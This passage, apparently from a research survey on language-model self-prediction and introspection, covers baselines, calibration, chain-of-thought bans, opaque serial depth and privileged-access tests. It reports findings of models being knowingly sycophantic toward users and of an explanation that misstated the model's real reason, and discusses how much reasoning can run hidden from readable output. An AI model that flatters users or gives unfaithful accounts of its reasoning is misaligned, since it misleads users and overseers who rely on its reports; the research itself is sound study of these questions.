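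A drawback of subtracting the baseline is that the highest possible skill falls as the baseline rises. A perfect predictor has a skill of only 0.05 when the baseline is 95%, while a predictor that is right 60% of the time has a skill of 0.10 when the baseline is 50%. Skill also doesn't show whether a model beat the baseline by using general knowledge of how language models respond.

### How high is "high accuracy"?

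Naphade and colleagues' definition of f-introspection requires "high accuracy" but sets no threshold. Suppose that for half of the prompts in a test, the second character of a model's response is "a" with 70% probability and "e" with 30%, and for the other half the probabilities are reversed. Always predicting "a" would be right 50% of the time. A model with perfect self-knowledge would predict the likelier character for each prompt and be right 70% of the time when responses are sampled randomly. A model that scored 60% would be halfway between the two, and the definition doesn't specify whether that counts as high accuracy.

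An absolute threshold of 80% would rule this model out, but it would also rule out the one with perfect self-knowledge. Measured as a gain over the baseline, the score is 10 points, which sounds small. A third option is to express the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (60 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.5

By this measure, the model has half the self-knowledge the test can detect. The share is the fairest of the three measures for comparing properties that differ in randomness, but it becomes unreliable when the baseline and the ceiling are close, because a one-point difference can then move it from 0 to 1.

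The right standard depends on the purpose. Researchers testing whether a model has any information about its own policy need the gain over the baseline or the share of the ceiling. A developer who wants a model to warn when it will break a rule needs to know how often the warnings are right, and a high share of a low ceiling doesn't help with that. It's best to publish the raw score, the baseline and the ceiling together, so that readers can calculate the figure they need.

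### Stating a probability and acting on it

There are two ways to get a predicted distribution from a model. Binder and colleagues repeat the hypothetical question and count the answers, and by this measure self-prediction training improved calibration. The other way is to ask the model once for a probability. The two methods can give different results, since a model could answer "a" every time but write "70%" when asked for the probability of "a".

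The probability a model gives for doing something can also differ from how often it does it. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a small programming task was to call any of a list of built-in functions, such as max(). After a few sentences of reasoning, it answered 0.92, expecting to use max(). Only one of five samples of its code called a listed function, a rate of 0.20. Five samples are few, but if the true rate were 0.92, a result this low would occur only about once in 5,000 sets of five.

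Their score for this answer is 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48, which seems high for such a large error. A model that always answered 0.5 would never score below 0.75, so the raw score is hard to interpret without that baseline.

Studies that compare two stated probabilities don't measure actual behaviour. In Naphade and colleagues' test with ethical dilemmas, both the prediction and the outcome are probabilities that the model writes down. The KL divergence between them measures how well the model predicts its later statement, but not how often it would choose each option.

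### Producing a distribution on request

Several studies have tested whether models can follow a distribution they can state. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the total variation distance between its descriptions and the target averaged 0.03. Eight prompts that asked for a single draw, including two with step-by-step reasoning, all produced errors of 0.43 or more.

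These descriptions match the request, but they would be poor self-predictions. A model that answers A every time but predicts it will do so 70% of the time is off by 30 percentage points. Jang and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, but the knowledge here is of the target in the prompt. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports the same kind of gap for coin flips.

The error comes from the forward pass, not from the program that picks tokens. For some targets, the scores of GPT-4o's two most likely answers differed by more than 14 nats. Producing a 70/30 split from a 14-nat gap would take a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 16.5, and OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

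Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning model OLMo3-7B-Think had to name a random digit without thinking first. It gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Its base model, which has not had this training, gave no digit more than 14%. Jang and colleagues found that an older OLMo model's error rose at each of three training stages after the base model, from 0.24 to 0.44.

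Larger models have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. If the models had done this, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. But an attacker who always chose the least-inspected server would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

A model that worked out that "a" was 70% likely, and tried to predict "a" in 70% of runs, would probably predict it every time. So when a model's self-predictions are calibrated, meaning their frequencies match those of its responses, the more likely explanation is that uncertainty about the response carries over into the probabilities for the prediction, without the model ever representing the number 70%.

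Training a model's behaviour, rather than its knowledge of that behaviour, can narrow the gap. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, Arabi and colleagues found that a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. After they rewarded the model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalised it for those it produced too often, the probability fell to 4.1%. On types of distribution not used in training, the median error beyond that of a perfect sampler fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

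Models do not always state a distribution more accurately than they sample from it. The same Qwen model could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, but when it had to write out the individual probabilities, they were as inaccurate as its samples. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares both methods on distributions of human answers in behavioural experiments. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution than when researchers sampled answers from them. Models built to simulate human behaviour tended to be more accurate when sampled, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second for its sampled answers and last for its stated distributions.

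### Can a model describe its own answers?

In those studies the distribution came from the prompt or from human behaviour. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether models can describe the distribution of their own answers. If a model usually names Paris as the main city of France but sometimes Marseille or Toulouse, a good description mentions all three and identifies Paris as the most likely.

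The SelfReflect metric scores a description by comparing it with 50 sampled answers to the question. A second language model sees another sampled answer with one word hidden and guesses that word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading the 50 answers. If the description contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should agree. The score measures how far apart they are, so lower is better.

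Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 models on 3,000 factual questions. Their baseline was each model's ordinary temperature-0 answer, with no mention of alternatives. When they asked a model to summarise all its possible answers in one response, the result was rarely better than the baseline. On a scale where most scores lie between 85 and 130, the best improvement was 1 point, and Gemma 3 4B did 16 points worse. Letting the models reason in writing first didn't reliably help, nor did using models trained for reasoning.

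The baseline is hard to beat because models often give the same answer every time they are asked a question. Qwen2.5 72B did this for half of the questions, and for those its ordinary answer is already a perfect description. When it reasoned before describing its answers, it tended to overstate how much they varied. For 36% of the questions, it described several possible answers although its sampled answers agreed.

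The models did better when they could see their own samples. Every model except the smallest beat the baseline, by 4 to 8 points, when given 20 of its own answers to summarise. These gains are small, but there may be little room for larger ones, since people who summarised a model's samples on one set of questions scored 90 and the model itself scored 88.

All 16 are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and more capable ones may do better. These models, at least, lacked a way to find out what their answers would be without first producing them. They could describe a distribution in words when given samples, so describing it was not the main obstacle.

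## What a ban on chain-of-thought rules out and what it leaves

A model that is allowed to use chain-of-thought can draft its response and find the property in the draft. A correct self-prediction would then show only that the model can continue a sentence and pick out a letter. The draft would usually match the real response, but might sometimes differ because the model writes it after a longer text than the original prompt.

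Naphade and colleagues ban written reasoning to prevent this, although they accept that such reasoning might improve the predictions. Binder and colleagues ban it because they hypothesise that basic introspective abilities do not depend on it. They leave introspection with chain-of-thought to later research.

Naphade and colleagues want to prevent self-simulation, but a ban on chain-of-thought only partly does this. The model can't write out a simulation, but it may still work out its likely response within its layers and derive the property there. Binder and colleagues suspect that their models succeed through this kind of internal self-simulation, and they treat it as the leading explanation.

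### "Fuji" in the middle layers

Binder and colleagues speculate that a model answers the question about the mountain in two hops. By some middle layer n, the model has computed the word it would output if the unfinished sentence were its whole input. By layer n + k, it has extracted that word's second character, and the last layer gives "u" a high score.

Predicting its own output without chain-of-thought is hard for a language model because that output normally appears only at the last layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute a separate stack of activations for each token of the text. Attention lets each layer use information from earlier tokens, but only what lower layers have computed there. Within a forward pass, information therefore moves forward through the text and up through the layers, but cannot return to a lower layer.

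If "Fuji" became available only in the last layer above the word "Mount", the network could still write it normally, because the program picks the token and feeds it back in at the first layer. But the network couldn't predict the word's spelling in advance, because no layer would remain to work it out. For a self-prediction, the network therefore has to form "Fuji" well before the last layer and retrieve its spelling in the layers that follow. If it could retrieve spellings only in its early layers, where it processes the words of its input, the second hop would fail even though the first had succeeded.

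The order of the text matters too. In Binder and colleagues' prompts, the question about the property comes after the quoted sentence, so the stacks above that sentence cannot depend on which property the question asks for. They can form "Fuji", as they would when continuing the text, but the second hop, from "Fuji" to the property, has to take place above the later tokens. The words "Suppose you were asked the following" come before the quoted sentence and can change what the network predicts there. To answer accurately, the network has to arrive at the response it would give without those words.

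Binder and colleagues did not look for the two hops inside a network, but they suggest doing so with open-weight models such as Llama 70B. Their indirect evidence is that their trained models were fairly well calibrated, from which they infer that a model might simulate the distribution of its possible responses as well as the most likely one.

### Counting the steps

How much of a response a model could simulate internally depends on how many computations it can do one after another. Each layer has to wait for the layer below it, and each forward pass has to wait for the token that the previous pass produced. If the network has L layers, a response of t tokens therefore takes

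t × L

layer computations in order, while a prediction that consists of a single token takes L. In a network with 80 layers, a film review of 300 tokens takes 24,000 and an immediate prediction about it takes 80. The budget is tight even for a response of one token, since the network must find both the word and its second letter in the 80 layers it normally uses to find the word. Adding layers would not close the gap, because they lengthen the computation of the response by the same factor.

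Layers are a rough unit, since a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count simple operations instead, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations that a system can run without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. Operations that run side by side do not lengthen the chain. Adding up 1,024 numbers, for example, takes 10 steps, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of

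11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. A longer prompt thus adds very little depth: doubling its length adds 20 steps. Each token the model writes, by contrast, allows another chain of up to about 11,000 steps that can build on the previous one.

Using a similar measure, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the depth of open-weight models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

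depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

d is the length of the list of activations above each token, S is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Only L is outside a logarithm, so widening a network or lengthening its input has much less effect than adding layers.

This count doesn't hold for some designs. A looped transformer runs through the same layers several times within one pass. A model with latent reasoning feeds its activations back to the bottom of the network without first turning them into a token. Such a model could in principle go through all the steps of a long response without writing any text, so a ban on chain-of-thought would exclude very little. Some reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is looped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is less than twice that of GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues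 consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

The step count limits correct prediction less than it limits simulation, because a property of a response can be much easier to compute than the response itself. A model asked to review a film that most critics hated can guess that its review will be negative. If most of its stories have a heroine called Clara, it can predict the name without composing the story. Training may provide more shortcuts. Sheffield and colleagues cite research in which a model learns to do several steps of its written reasoning within one pass, with no increase in depth.

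Binder and colleagues use the limit to explain why their models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a review. The step count makes this explanation plausible. It also means that an ordinary transformer that immediately predicts a property of a 300-token response cannot have repeated the whole computation that normally produces the response. The same applies to the ethical dilemmas in Naphade and colleagues' benchmark, where the model predicts the verdict it would reach after reasoning in writing. Correct predictions there must come from something shorter than the reasoning, such as an initial leaning that the reasoning rarely overturns.

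### How far models get without writing

Questions that chain facts together give a rough idea of how many hops a model can make when it answers immediately. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, since Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon. Success can be misleading, because a model may have a shortcut from the question to the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The training data may contain many texts that mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could answer without retrieving the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

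Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reduced the problem by chaining unrelated facts and choosing types of question for which the most common answer is right less than 5% of the time. One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, the 34th state is Kansas, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without writing out any steps. Some tests added filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question.

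| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best setting) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

These scores may underestimate how well a model could do the two hops of a self-prediction. The first hop in the Fuji example is predicting the next word, which a model practises throughout its training, rather than recalling an obscure fact. How a model acquired its knowledge also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was real.

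Other results suggest that the second hop can be a serious obstacle even when it looks trivial. Greenblatt asked models to add two numbers they had to recall, such as the age at which someone died and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right, but only 7.3% of its answers were right when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Getting from a number to an element is about as simple as getting from "Fuji" to "u", but the model needs the sum before it can start. A model may likewise predict itself wrongly because, after forming the right response, it has too few layers left to extract the property.

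Filler tokens help even though they contain no information about the problem. They add room for parallel work. The network computes activations at every layer for each filler token, and the computation at the answer position can draw on all of them, but the longest chain of sequential steps is still only L layers. In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the question helped about as much as filler. Repetition also lets the network process the early words of the question again with access to the later ones.

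The ability to use filler tokens for computation seems to be fairly new in general-purpose models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks after special training, but that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives direct evidence that two newer models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute with the filler. When researchers transplanted the stored activations above the filler tokens from one problem into another, the model's answers switched accordingly.

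But more filler does not always mean more reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared 17 types of filler on four-digit multiplication with Qwen3-235B, and the benefit varied greatly by type. Some types also changed how the model responded in general. No type helped on multi-step arithmetic, where the model scored close to zero. Filler never matched ordinary chain-of-thought.

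GPT-6 Astra does much better than these models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra answered every question correctly on a test with chains of up to ten look-ups, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The main result is an estimate of Astra's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's time horizon is probably between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The upper end is very uncertain because the test suite had too few long tasks. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. Without those, the estimate was 2.5 hours. Astra's abilities are also uneven, with scores of 31% on sudoku and 15% on a related number puzzle called KenKen.

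Binder and colleagues tested models of GPT-4's generation, which could do little multi-step reasoning without writing it out. An Astra-class model has more room to simulate itself internally, so their negative results may not hold for it.

### Enforcing the ban

The simplest way to enforce the ban is to instruct the model not to use chain-of-thought, as in Naphade and colleagues' prompts. If the model writes out its reasoning anyway, the experimenter can see this and discard the answer. Reasoning in a hidden scratchpad is harder to detect, and some models do it by default.

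The required format can also allow some extra computation. Naphade and colleagues ask for the word inside a JSON object, a format that programs can read easily:

{ "word": "The" }

The model has to produce about five tokens of brackets, quotation marks and labels before the answer, and each takes a forward pass. The format fixes these tokens, so they cannot carry a draft of the response, but the extra forward passes could still help the model, as filler tokens can. The effect is probably small, since ten filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for 500 tokens.

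Hidden reasoning is the more serious problem, because it would let a model write out its full response before predicting it. Naphade and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. They specify the temperature and output format for their benchmark, but no setting that turned hidden reasoning off. At least some of the models they tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, can use it. Hidden reasoning cannot explain all their results, though, because Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't have it, scored best at predicting a word of its response.

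Some newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, don't let users turn reasoning off. Greenblatt therefore wrote the beginning of Gemini 3 Pro's answer, showed it 20 examples of immediate answers, and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. There was still a small chance that the model had reasoned and OpenRouter had failed to return the text. Willison (2026) tried out Astra's settings and found that its reasoning can't be turned off either. The researchers who estimated Astra's time horizon set the reasoning effort to low, told the model to answer from recall, and checked the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which was zero in all 71,000 samples of their filler experiments. Tests of self-prediction should include the same check.

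A prompt can also undermine the ban by inviting the model to think. In one of Naphade and colleagues' tasks, the model sees a text it has generated and must write a prompt that would lead to it. The instructions tell the model to think about the prompt first and then give its answer, which it could take as permission to reason in writing. For the ethical dilemmas, one version of the prompt for an immediate verdict tells the model to think carefully and then output only two lines with probabilities. A model with a hidden scratchpad might well use it here, which would make the test harder to pass because the immediate verdict is the baseline that self-prediction has to beat.

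An experimenter who can see the model's next-token scores can avoid most of these problems. They supply the beginning of the answer, so that the next token must be the answer itself, and read the scores after a single forward pass. Christian and Mazor (2026) used this method with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

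### Predicting a decision made in ignorance

Christian and Mazor tested whether a model can predict what it would decide if it lacked a certain piece of information. People are bad at this. In hindsight bias, for example, someone who has learned how an event turned out misjudges what they would have expected beforehand.

The experiment used 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" was always the favourable outcome. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used the pronoun "they". These redacted prompts are the object-level prompts, and the model's responses to them are its truly blinded decisions.

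The response r is the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token, which equals the logarithm of the odds:

r = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

At r = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at r = 2 "yes" is about seven times as likely as "no". For each instruction, Christian and Mazor measured the average absolute gap between the response to the full scenario and the blinded response. A perfect self-prediction would have a gap of zero.

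| Instruction with the full scenario | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only the redacted version, shown after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models came closest to their blinded decisions when they had no special instruction, and were furthest from them when asked directly for a self-prediction. For Qwen, the typical gap in the odds grew from a factor of about 4 to more than 200. Such a gap doesn't necessarily change the answer. For example, if r rises from 3 to 12, the model answers "yes" in both cases.

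The result for the redacted version is perhaps the most surprising. With the full scenario still in the context, the models' responses stayed far from the blinded ones, even though the models also had the exact object-level prompt and only had to respond to it as usual. This shortcut, which Binder and colleagues designed their questions to block, would have given a perfect score here.

Part of the gap may come from wording. The experimenters supplied the opening phrase of Qwen's answers, and it differed between conditions. Asking what Qwen would have decided without knowing race and gender also made it more inclined to say "yes" in general. Supplying an opening phrase was not possible with GPT-4.1, so it had the same system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) in every condition. Its gap also more than doubled, so the different opening phrases cannot be the whole explanation,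 but the question was still worded differently between conditions. Experimenters could measure the effect of wording by asking what the model would have decided without knowing race and gender when the scenario already omits them.

A model can become fairer without getting better at predicting its own outputs. With the redacted version in context, neither model's responses differed significantly by race or gender, although the gaps were nearly two to three times those without instruction. In other cases the bias reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 on average, but it favoured female applicants by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing their gender.

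Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and reading the reply. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Without any such instruction, they hardly used it. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but 18% of them contained a gendered pronoun, as did 65% of Qwen's.

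Christian and Mazor gave the models the decision of a properly blinded copy to see what they would do with a correct reply. Both models mostly adopted that decision. Their gaps fell below those in the first row of the table, and no significant bias by race or gender remained. This is a thorough form of written self-simulation. The copy writes the response in a separate context that contains only the redacted prompt, so the original model doesn't need to be able to predict itself.

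A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The models read both sides of 60 disputes and had to say who was right. Labelling a position as the user's raised Qwen's support for it by 16.1 on the same logarithmic scale and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Asking the models to answer as if they didn't know which side was the user's reduced but did not remove this effect. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic turned it against the user by 5.9.

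Each model then received the verdict of a copy of itself given only neutral labels such as "Person D". Qwen accepted this verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, and both tended to accept it more often when it favoured the user. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The results show that a model can have its own blinded response in the context and still give a different answer. It is harder to establish that the model does so knowingly, because a bias towards the user could also affect how much weight it gives the copy's verdict.

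A model that can call a fresh copy of itself can obtain the response without simulating anything internally, even if it writes no reasoning. A test of self-prediction that bans chain-of-thought therefore has to ban such calls too.

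## When a correct self-prediction shows privileged access

A model with no scratchpad and no copy of itself to consult may still correctly predict the "u" in "Fuji" as an outsider could, by guessing what language models tend to say about mountains. To rule this out, researchers look for privileged access, a way of knowing about a system that is available to the system itself but not to an equally well-equipped outsider. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. People know they are hungry without observing themselves, while everyone else has to infer it from their expressions or words.

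The usual test compares the model with an outsider, normally a second model that makes cross-predictions. The argument goes as follows:

- The outsider had the same information about the model as the model itself.
- The outsider was at least as capable.
- The model still predicted itself better than the outsider did.
- Therefore the model used something that the outsider lacked.

Binder and colleagues make this argument about their fine-tuned models, which predicted their own behaviour better than second models trained on that behaviour did. There are objections to every step of the argument.

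### Did the outsider have the same information?

A model can seem to read its own activations when everything it needs is in the prompt. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence of introspection. But the labels came from a classifier that separated immoral actions from acceptable ones, so the model could have learned the moral pattern from the examples.

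Singh and colleagues then trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. It still found a direction in the activations, but the direction had no recognisable meaning. The model's accuracy dropped to nearly what it would get by always giving the more common label.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing facts that nobody could infer from the prompt. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose between condos, refrigerators and other goods on behalf of 100 invented people. The researchers randomly set the weight each person gave to each feature, and the training data contained only choices. When asked, the model stated weights that correlated at 0.54 with those behind its choices, compared with a correlation of 0.10 with the same weights without the training. An outsider who saw only the conversation in which the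 model stated its weights could not have known the weights behind its choices, but one who watched it make enough choices could have worked them out, as the researchers did.

Whether the outsider had the same information as the model therefore depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. If it can query the model, it can send the object-level prompt and read the response, so the model has no privileged access to its own behaviour relative to that outsider. Predicting better than an outsider that knows nothing about the model shows very little. Cross-prediction experiments use an outsider between these extremes, which learns from many examples of the model's behaviour but never sees the response it has to predict.

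The model might still have information from its original training that those examples lack. This explanation becomes less likely if more examples no longer improve the outsider's predictions.

### Was the outsider capable enough?

An outsider may predict the model's outputs less accurately than the model does because the outsider is bad at prediction in general, so experimenters prefer one stronger than the model. But a strong outsider may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to access, such as knowing more about the world.

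This happened in *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to judge answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen scores higher on the exam itself (83.5%, against Llama's 78.3%), so it can more often detect a wrong answer.

The researchers then hid the answers, so the models had to predict from the question alone whether Llama would get it right. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama has little special knowledge of its own correctness. But Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a model that always predicted success would score about the same. These figures don't show that either model could tell easy questions from hard ones, and if neither could,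 we can learn little from comparing their scores about which has better access.

Their other results are better evidence. They trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the track records of eight models, including its own, and showed it the answers it had to judge. It judged its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% after training on its own record alone. On answers by Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training, it scored 80.0%, while a version trained on Phi-3-mini's record scored 78.7%. Much of the skill therefore seems to carry over from one model to another, although judging correctness is a different task from self-prediction.

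### Agreement can hide an advantage

The same questions tend to be hard for different models, which can hide a model's real advantage in predicting its own successes. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compared three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On about 80% of factual questions, any two of them were either both right or both wrong. A model that could perfectly predict which questions it would get right could therefore predict another model's successes with about 80% accuracy, without any information about that other model.

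Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations at the end of the question, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random question the model gets right above a random one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

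On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with a model's own activations than with those of the best other model. The comparison includes a larger model, Qwen3 32B, that the researchers added. A dagger marks statistically significant differences.

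| Model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034† | 0.025† | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032† | 0.018† | 0.020† | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015† | 0.015† | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022† | 0.015† | −0.009 |

The advantage is small for facts and absent for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success with facts depends on what each model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which is available to any model. Consistent with this, the advantage for facts is absent in the early layers and grows towards the later ones.

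However, looking only at disagreements puts the outsider at a disadvantage. A probe on another model's activations will partly detect whether that other model gets the question right, which on these questions is always the opposite of whether the first model does. The gap could therefore arise even if the first model's activations contained nothing special, although it would still show that one of the two networks carries information specific to itself. It's also unclear whether a model can use such information when asked, because the researchers read the activations directly instead of asking the models.

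### Access or similarity?

Song and colleagues argue that a model could predict its own outputs better than a well-informed, capable outsider without having privileged access. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and that similarity alone can make its predictions more accurate.

A model may predict its own answers better than another model does without having privileged access to them. In an invented example, models A and B would both name autumn as their favourite season, and model C would name spring. When asked to predict any model's answer, each gives its own. A therefore predicts itself correctly and C gets A wrong, but A predicts B just as well as it predicts itself.

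Song and colleagues therefore tested whether models predict themselves better than they predict nearly identical models. They used 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, none trained in self-prediction. Some differed only in the random numbers their training started from. For each model, they compared ΔDirect, the preference in its probabilities, with ΔMeta, the preference it states when asked.

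The analysis of the grammar test covered only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, to leave room for differences between models. The word-prediction test had 4,000 items, each with the beginning of a text and two candidates for the next word. A quarter of the texts came from Wikipedia and a quarter from recent news. The other half were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words, which have no right next word for all the models to agree on.

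In simplified form, the analysis fits this equation to every pair of models A and B, including pairs in which A and B are the same model:

r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B) = b₀ + b₁ · similarity(A, B) + b₂ · [A = B]

The left side is the correlation between A's answers and the probabilities B assigns. Similarity is the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect scores, and the last term is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models had privileged access, b₂ would be positive, because a model's answers would match its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts.

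Song and colleagues found no such effect in either test. In the grammar test, more similar models predicted each other better (b₁ = 0.10). But after controlling for similarity, the correlation was about 0.05 lower for a model paired with itself than for different models from the same family or for unrelated models, whereas privileged access would make it higher. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at the largest models.

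The test had little signal to analyze, because the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar test. The models answered most grammar questions correctly, so they could interpret the questions, but their answers seem to draw on different knowledge than their probabilities do. Another weakness is that the result depends on whether the linear trend still holds at the far end of the similarity scale, where a model paired with itself always falls.

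To explain the advantage Binder and colleagues found, Song and colleagues point out that those models had been fine-tuned to predict themselves and that the comparison didn't control for similarity. They accept that larger, closed models might give a positive result.

Lindsey instead concludes from the same studies that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. In the seasons example, A relies on its own leaning towards autumn, which C lacks, even though B shares it. An exact copy of a model would predict it as well as it predicts itself, but that would hardly show that the original has no access to itself.

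The disagreement is partly about whether a nearly identical model counts as an outsider. An experiment could avoid this question by using prompts to which two nearly identical models, A and B, respond differently. If A predicts its own response to those prompts and not B's, their similarity can't explain the result.

### Explanations that help an outsider

A positive result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

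gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is one third. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. The paper attributes the difference partly to privileged access.

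This task is quite different from self-prediction without chain-of-thought. The model can write at any length, it describes its reasons instead of predicting a response, and another model makes the prediction. The similarity objection also applies. Two models that agree about one patient may disagree about the next, so a very similar model might have written an equally helpful explanation.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that reason. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

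### Three definitions and one mountain

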